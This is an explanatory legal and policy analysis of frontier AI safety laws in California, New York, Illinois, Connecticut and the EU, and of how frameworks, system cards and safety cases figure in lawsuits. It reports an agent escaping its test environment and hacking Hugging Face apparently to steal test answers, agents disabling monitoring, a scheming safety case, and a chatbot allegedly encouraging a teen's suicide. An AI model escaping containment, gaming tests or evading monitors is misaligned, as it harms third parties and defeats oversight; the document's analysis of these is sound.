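# Mandated AI safety documentation as a tool for lawsuits, delay and incumbent advantage

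## What AI developers must document and how a document can reach a court

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and lawmakers usually define it by the amount of computation used to train it. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws that require developers of these models to document how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. In the three states, much of this documentation is public. All three state laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without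 meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Lawmakers require documentation rather than particular safeguards because nobody is sure yet which safeguards to mandate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench bad policy if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. California responded by letting companies design their own risk management, making them disclose it, and giving officials some means of checking it.

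But a plaintiff's lawyer can quote a safety document in a lawsuit, and an opponent of a new model can cite a gap in the paperwork to seek a delay in its release. A company with a large compliance staff can also absorb a documentation requirement that would strain a smaller competitor. How justified these fears are depends a good deal on what the documents contain and who may act on them.

### The documents

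A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a risk threshold. Companies wrote them before any state required them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists several, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a framework to address ten topics, including the developer's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and the risks of using a model inside the company.

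A system card, or model card, accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, test results, risks and safeguards. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, includes a rule about alert thresholds. If a model stays below the threshold for a dangerous capability, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach that capability either. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" at each release, but a developer may put the required contents in a system card.

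The card is based on the developer's risk assessment, meaning the tests and reasoning used to judge how dangerous the model is. Anthropic publishes some of this work as risk reports, which the nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed. Under the state laws, a large developer has to publish only summaries of its assessments and their results, and can keep the full versions private.

A safety case goes further, because it has to reach a conclusion. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a working awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so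 the company concluded that the model could not cause such harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett and colleagues, 2026) criticized this argument, particularly its first step. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither disaster required stealth. The reviewers also found that the document did not define "severe harm", and they could not tell whether Google had relied on it when deciding to release the model. Their review was friendly and commended Google for publishing, but a hostile lawyer could use the same method, since numbered premises show an opponent which claims to attack.

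SB 53 requires developers to send officials incident reports only for "critical safety incidents", and most of the definition requires actual harm: someone tampers with or steals model weights and death or injury follows, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The report can be short, with a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use was involved. California exempts filed reports from its public records law, so outsiders have no official example to read, and the state's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027. *Trust but Verify* mentions models that exploited unknown software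 flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an intrusion would trigger a report only if it also fitted one of the categories above.

### What each law requires

SB 53 set the pattern. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a more demanding bill that faced industry opposition (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents. A frontier developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework, follow it, and add risk summaries to its transparency reports. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the Act but do not face its fines.

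Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and no large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and unlike a licence application it contains no safety findings for an official to approve.

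Illinois copied most of this and added an annual independent audit, the first such mandate in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), the auditor sees unredacted material, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), is much narrower. Its frontier section protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it does not require a public framework.

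Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, it covers documentation that the provider must draw up and keep current, partly for officials and partly for businesses that build on the model. Article 55 adds evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and security duties for models with "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The delay that the EU granted in 2026 applies to a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk AI systems, which moved to December 2027 and later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*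 (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5, frontier section | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, with Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Law since July 2026; most duties start 1 January 2027, framework and audit 1 January 2028 | In force since 1 October 2026 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
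| Who has duties | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds, for models with a New York link | Same thresholds | Same thresholds, for firms doing business in the state | All general-purpose model providers; more duties for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What the public sees | Framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Nothing | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
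| What goes to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same, plus disclosure statement | Same as New York | No routine filing | Technical documentation on request; safety framework and model reports; serious incident reports |
| Main deadlines | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Internal channel by 1 January 2027 | Framework final two weeks before market release; serious incidents without undue delay |
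| Top penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | $1,000 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who may act | Attorney General; employees over retaliation | Attorney General; no private right of action | Attorney General; no private right of action | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
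| Text or summary | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | Connecticut General Assembly | European Commission |

None of the four state laws requires a safety case in the strict sense. A developer can comply by describing its approach and summarising its results, without arguing that the model is safe enough to release. The European Code comes closer. Its text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes the elements of a safety case: signatories set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, run a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and decide whether the model meets the criteria. But the strict form is not compulsory in Europe either, because a provider may decline to sign and show compliance by other appropriate means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

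### From complaint to settlement

A statute that creates a private right of action lets private persons, not just officials, sue over a breach. New York and Illinois expressly rule one out. California's SB 53 is worded slightly differently, allowing only the Attorney General to recover the civil penalty. The only private suit it creates is for safety employees who suffer retaliation.

Private litigants can still use these documents, because all three legislatures added a clause preserving rights and remedies under other laws. An injured person can sue for negligence, a customer for deceptive marketing, or a shareholder for securities fraud, and each can offer a framework or system card as evidence. It is unsettled whether a breach of the disclosure statute itself can support such a claim. The law firm Akerman, writing about the Illinois bill shortly before it became law, called this an open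 question and said consumer-protection claims would likely test it.

An American civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts and the legal claim. This stage is cheap. The court fee is typically a few hundred dollars, and the main expense is the lawyer's time. A published framework lowers the cost further because the lawyer can find the company's promises on its website before the company hands over any internal emails.

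The defendant will usually reply with a motion to dismiss (a demurrer, in California's state courts). The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they amount to a valid claim. In federal court those facts must make the claim plausible, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), partly out of concern that the expense of the next stage pushes defendants into settling weak cases. A safety document can help the plaintiff by supplying concrete statements in place of suspicions. It can also help the defendant, because when a complaint relies on a document, the judge can often read all of it, including the caveats the plaintiff left out.

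If the court lets the claim proceed, full discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant material and answer questions, some of them under oath. In a dispute between an individual and an AI company, the company holds nearly all the material, including test logs, drafts, internal messages and the notes of whoever approved the release. Lawyers have to collect and review it, and engineers have to answer questions. This is expensive, and the company pays most of it. Under the usual American rule, each side pays its own lawyers whatever the outcome, so a developer that wins does not get that money back.

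Mandated documents help plaintiffs target their discovery requests. A plaintiff can learn from a developer's framework which assessments should exist, and from its transparency report how far outside evaluators took part. There may also be an unredacted version to request, because a developer in California, New York or Illinois may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages before publishing but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The public-records exemptions restrict the agencies that hold filed reports. They do not by themselves protect the developer's copy from discovery, although a judge can order the parties to keep it confidential.

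After discovery, a judge may decide the case without a trial, or it may go to trial. Most civil cases end before trial, often in a settlement. A plaintiff who wants something stopped will ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, and may seek a preliminary injunction that lasts while the case continues. To decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a federal judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning, the risk of irreparable harm, the hardship to each side and the public interest. The plaintiff normally has to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

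### When a use becomes a misuse

The settlement fear comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a plaintiff has a 2% chance of winning $10 million, so that the claim is worth $200,000 on its merits. Suppose also that defending it through discovery and trial would cost the developer $2 million. (Both figures are invented.) If *p* is the chance of losing, *D* the damages and *C* the remaining cost of defence, the developer saves money by settling for anything below

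*pD* + *C* = $200,000 + $2,000,000 = $2.2 million.

Over nine-tenths of that ceiling is unrelated to whether the developer did anything wrong. Lawyers call this kind of payment nuisance value. To get it, the plaintiff must survive the motion to dismiss, or look likely to, and must credibly threaten to continue at their own expense. A company that expects many such suits may also fight the early ones, even when settling would cost less, to discourage the rest.

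A rival or campaigner who wants to obstruct a developer may gain from every week a model stays off the market, even if they lose the final ruling, but they first need someone with the power to stop a release. The state disclosure laws offer little help, because a developer publishes its transparency report before or at release without needing an official to accept it. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to file the disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, which would not delay a company with $500 million in revenue for long. The European Commission has more power because it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An outsider who wants a delay there still has to persuade officials to act, and the Commission's AI Office describes technical talks with the provider as its first choice.

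The third fear is that the burden falls hardest on smaller rivals, which can happen without a lawsuit. Much of the cost of a safety document is the same whether ten thousand people use the model or a hundred million do. Reviewing Google's safety case took six people about a day a week each for three months, and they were only checking an argument somebody else had written. The revenue threshold reduces the problem in the United States, where Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies. The problem may be greater in Europe. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the computing threshold might soon take in hundreds of models.

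The test that separates misuse from ordinary enforcement is whether an action would benefit the person taking it even if the claim were weak. An attorney general who sues over a missing framework collects a penalty only by proving the violation, so the suit is enforcement even if the official has political ambitions. A competitor who reports a real breach purely out of self-interest is also enforcing the law. A plaintiff who files a weak claim because discovery will cost the developer more than a settlement is misusing the document, and so is an opponent who expects to lose the case but gain a six-month delay. When a large company lobbies for a costly duty, there is no legal claim to assess, so the test is whether the duty would benefit the company even if it did nothing for safety.

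The test is based on payoffs because motives are hard to prove. It is still difficult to apply, because the statutes are so new that nobody can say confidently which claims are weak, and a settlement usually leaves that question unanswered. A single case will rarely be conclusive. Patterns across cases are more informative, such as how many suits judges dismiss early and whether payments rise with the strength of the evidence.

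Trade groups have pressed the worry hardest. During the Illinois debate, the head of Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, said the bill would create a regime "that's all liability and no standards". The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned of "process for process's sake", and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would make highly subjective judgments. Akerman, which collected these objections, took the concern about an immature audit market seriously but described the bill as intentionally modest. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it throughout, and Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said it would help set a baseline for every leading developer. Their support is decent evidence that two likely defendants do not expect the law to bring many weak lawsuits against them. It is much weaker evidence about the burden on smaller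 rivals, since both companies already had their own frameworks and would lose little if others had to write one.

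## Holding a developer to its own published safety framework

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. SB 53 made the framework binding. Under the statute's text in AGORA, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The state decides which topics the framework must cover and leaves the specific commitments to the company. For example, a company must describe how it sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it can set them wherever it likes.

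### How a company's own words become the rule

Under the penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General does not have to show that the failure hurt anyone or that the broken promise was sensible. The severity of the violation affects only the size of the penalty, up to the $1 million limit.

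SB 53 separately bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The law does not define "materially", but lawyers usually take the word to mean important enough to influence a reasonable reader.

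This second rule exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help build a weapon, and a better test later shows that it can. The exception protects the company if its staff believed the claim and had run sensible tests, but not if they already had a contrary result. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments added the exception and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

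The exception applies only to statements. A company that misreads its own framework and skips a safeguard has still failed to comply, even if the mistake was honest. Good faith might persuade a judge to set a lower penalty, but the text does not make it a defence.

A developer can more easily escape a commitment by changing its framework. SB 53 lets a large developer do this at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore does little to stop a company from openly weakening its safeguards. It mainly forbids a company from publishing one commitment and doing something else.

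Enforcement depends on somebody noticing that a developer has departed from its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review only the reports that developers send. There is no equivalent channel for reporting framework breaches, and in practice outsiders have compared the published documents with each other and gone to the press.

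### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that a "high" rating required further safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving the developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

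OpenAI did not contest the rating. It argued that Midas had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It gave this interpretation in the system card it issued with the model. It also argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group.

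Both parts of that defence have weaknesses. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Midas said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on proxies until it built better tests. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

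A judge hearing the case under SB 53 would have to start with the framework's wording. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI here, but a safety framework is not a contract, and it is unsettled whether courts would read one the same way. If the judge preferred OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether proxy tests were an acceptable way to show that the model lacked autonomy. If the judge preferred Midas's reading, OpenAI would have broken its framework even if it had acted in good faith. Good faith would then matter only to a separate charge that the company had misled the public by saying it complied.

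The timing is the most awkward part for OpenAI, because it explained the limit on the safeguard in the same release that would otherwise have triggered the safeguard. But it did explain the limit publicly. If it had also amended the framework and published a justification, Midas would have had a much weaker legal complaint about the same model with the same safeguards. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, made a similar point when he called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which only has to choose its plan, be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

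An accusation like this could be misused to gain attention, which even a weak one might bring, but attention does not force a developer to pay. Midas could not sue under SB 53, so it had no claim to settle. It also could not collect a penalty or hold back a model that was already out. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the new legal requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed the company to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, each with its own mitigations.

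OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier in any category. In September, Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year, and stressed the lack of a loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

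OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices meet particular regulations. That answer treats the newer document as a guide to existing practice, while Midas treats it as a set of promises. Midas has the stronger argument if this is the framework that SB 53 required OpenAI to adopt, because the statute requires a company to comply with its framework as well as publish it.

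The September allegation is stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpretation. OpenAI also had to publish the risk summaries that SB 53 requires at each release. If it assigned the tiers but left them out, it has to explain why the summaries omit them. If it never assigned them, it has to explain why it did not follow the framework. Its best reply may be that the Preparedness Framework results cover the same ground under other names. That could work for cyberattacks and weapons. It is much harder to make for loss of control, which is one of the three routes to catastrophe in the statute's own definition. (Harmful manipulation is not, so a missing tier there matters less under the summary rule, though OpenAI still promised one.)

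Three violations would carry a maximum penalty of $3 million, a small sum for OpenAI. A finding that the company had ignored its own safety rules would probably worry it more.

### The Hugging Face break-in

When Midas made its second accusation, OpenAI was already in trouble for losing control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well the agent could attack computer systems. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had left off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI meant the agent to stay in an isolated environment, but it exploited a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

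California alleges that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

This looks like the sort of event that a frontier AI law should bring to officials' attention. Yet Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That conclusion is understandable given the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The categories for stolen model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none was reported. Five datasets also fall far short of a billion dollars of damage, so no catastrophic risk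 had materialised.

The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. A lawyer could argue that it applies here, but it would be difficult. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and were cheating on a test, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a deception of OpenAI. The behaviour must also show materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke such deception might also help OpenAI, although it designed this test to elicit hacking, not to see whether the agents would deceive its own staff.

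The gap was partly deliberate. The late amendments that added the good-faith exception also narrowed some incident categories to cover only incidents that caused actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said after the break-in that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law. The European definition has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that only one of the definition's categories, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly fit the Hugging Face case.

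In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that feared many opportunistic claims under SB 53 would be unlikely to ask for a stronger version. But the request came a month after the hack, when asking for tougher rules was also good public relations.

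SB 53 could still apply to the break-in even though its reporting rule did not. A framework must cover internal risks, including a model circumventing oversight, and large developers must normally send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If OpenAI's framework promised a standard of isolation or monitoring that OpenAI did not meet, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though the company had no incident to report.

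### Public enforcement without SB 53

The first states to act had no frontier AI laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of the intrusion, staff complaints about testing and every policy meant to keep evaluations safe. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers.

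The officials took their facts from news reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's announcement of the incident. They cited no framework or system card. They did not need mandated documents to make the accusation, because the victim had detected the attack and described it publicly.

In the letter, the officials also told OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that the tests were under control. The letter was not a court order, but it is the closest thing in this episode to an attempt at delay. A developer needs these tests to find out whether a model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold, so a long halt would leave its framework without the evidence it depends on. This drawback does not make the demand misuse, because the officials were responding to a real break-in and left OpenAI a way to resume testing.

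California acted more slowly but went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53. The state's nuisance theory is that escaped agents could threaten systems everyone depends on. *California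 AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state's examples include power grids and hospitals.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because California courts allow a plaintiff to use a breach of another statute to prove that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, the state instead accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public, which it can try to prove without SB 53.

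Bonta does make one allegation that sounds like a framework claim: OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The opening paragraphs do not identify those policies. They describe OpenAI's public assurances in general terms, including that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and quote a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta also cited two OpenAI publications. In the first, from October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In the second, a November research report, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

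SB 53 does not require a developer to publish either kind of report. Both were useful to the state because they were candid, so a company worried about giving opponents evidence has as much reason to worry about its research blog as about its mandated documents.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Even so, Bonta complained that the company had mostly answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted communications. If an attorney general with subpoena power had this much trouble getting information, a private plaintiff with only the public framework would know much less when filing suit.

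OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims, so the state's account remains an allegation, apart from the facts OpenAI has acknowledged.

Bonta has not said why he left SB 53 out of the caption, even though it was written for these companies. He may have done so because the other two laws offer broader remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides for a fine. Under the other two laws, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its conduct, return money to people who lost it, and give up profits it made from unlawful practices.

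The money is harder to compare. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

less than half of one maximum penalty under SB 53. But courts do not have to count that way. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, because it counted misleading communications individually. If a judge treated OpenAI's safety assurances similarly, the total could be far larger than anything SB 53 would be likely to produce.

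This is ordinary enforcement by the payoff test. But the suit shows that a developer can face legal claims beyond SB 53's limits on who can sue and for how much. Nonprofits and other states have also sued OpenAI under general law.

### Whether enforceability rewards vague promises

A common worry about a law like SB 53 is that it is more likely to punish developers that promise specific safeguards than those that promise only to "consider appropriate measures," because a vague promise is hard to break. Lawyers would then have a reason to delete the specifics as soon as the framework becomes binding. The incentive is real, because the statute requires only that a framework describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. A framework that ignored a topic would not comply, but one that covered it blandly might.

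OpenAI's documents allow a rough test of this worry. The wording at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute comes from the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI issued in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so fear of the law's penalties cannot explain why the passage was ambiguous. But once SB 53 took effect in 2026, what had been a drafting flaw became part of OpenAI's defence. The company's first clarification under the new law also narrowed the promise by adding long-range autonomy as a condition. This fits the worry fairly well.

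The May 2026 framework adds categories for loss of control and harmful manipulation, divides each category into tiers and attaches mitigations to every tier. A company trying to avoid commitments would not normally do this. Outsiders can check these promises, and Midas did so within months.

OpenAI probably became more specific because the EU's Code of Practice asked for specifics. The document's four categories are the same four risks that the Code tells its signatories to assess, and the Code also calls for risk tiers. OpenAI's description of the document as an account of how its practices fit regulatory requirements also supports this explanation. SB 53 made the resulting document enforceable in California. The pressure to be vague appeared later, in OpenAI's argument that the document explains its practices.

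This comparison covers one company and two frameworks, so it cannot settle much. It does suggest that the worry is strongest where a law enforces promises without saying what they must contain. California can still address this. *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed frameworks should be among the design choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. A minimum level of detail would make it harder to write a framework too vague to violate, and harder for a company with a weak plan to excuse itself by pointing to the plan's wording. It would also give officials a firmer basis for using SB 53 itself the next time an agent escapes.

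## Safety documents as evidence in injury, deception and shutdown lawsuits

A person harmed by an AI product can sue under laws far older than SB 53 and offer a framework or system card as evidence. In a negligence case, for example, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused an injury as a result. A developer that described a danger before the injury can hardly deny that it knew about the danger or that harm was foreseeable. If it already used a safeguard on another model, it will also struggle to argue that none was available.

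### A system card in a wrongful-death suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. In a later suit, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats much of their account, including a message in which ChatGPT told him it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings".

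The parents' main evidence was the chat history, but they also used OpenAI's safety documents to argue that the company could have caught the problem. Shortly before they sued, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 that also gave results for GPT-4o, the model their son had used. According to the parents' complaint, GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent it one prompt at a time, but its score fell to 73.5% when they tested it over several turns of conversation.

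This is good evidence that a more realistic test was feasible, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before the death. The card came out four months afterward, and OpenAI may have developed the longer test during those months. To prove earlier knowledge, the parents would need internal records from before April 2025. Their lawyers can use the card to identify which test results to request in discovery.

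In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its instructions on conversations about suicide. They compared successive versions of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Plaintiffs can trace every such change when a developer publishes dated versions of its rules.

OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Raine had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2026, families with death claims against OpenAI were still arguing in San Francisco over whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

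No state frontier AI law was in force when OpenAI published the card, so a lawyer worried about similar suits could have advised the company to publish less. Since January 2026, SB 53 has limited that option, at least for catastrophic risks.

### Rules that decide how much a document counts

Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. But a plaintiff may use the opposing party's own statements, including those of people it authorised to speak for it, under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) and sections 1220 and 1222 of California's Evidence Code. Raine's parents can use this exception to offer the GPT-5 card as proof that GPT-4o did badly in long conversations. OpenAI cannot use it to prove that its other tests went well, so it would need a witness or a different exception. It can still ask the judge to admit the surrounding passages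 if a quotation is misleading on its own.

News reports are harder to use as evidence because a reporter who quotes an executive is also making an out-of-court statement, so the plaintiff may have to find the recording or question the executive. A framework on the company's website avoids that problem. Florida's lawyers drew a similar distinction in their complaint, alleging OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and everything else on "information and belief", the usual phrase for things a party thinks are true but cannot yet prove.

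A broken statute can help a plaintiff more than a broken promise. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, a California court presumes that a defendant was negligent if four conditions hold:

- the defendant violated a statute;
- the violation caused the injury;
- the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury;
- the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. Some other states treat the violation only as evidence for the jury to weigh.

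A company's internal rules do not normally set its legal duties, because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. SB 53, however, requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. An injured person could therefore argue that a developer violated the statute by skipping a safeguard its framework promised.

The argument would fail in most injury cases. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so a court would probably not see one person's suicide as the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The victim of a mass cyberattack on hospitals would have a better case, but would still have to show that the missing safeguard would have stopped the attack, which will almost never be possible if all that was missing was a paragraph in a transparency report.

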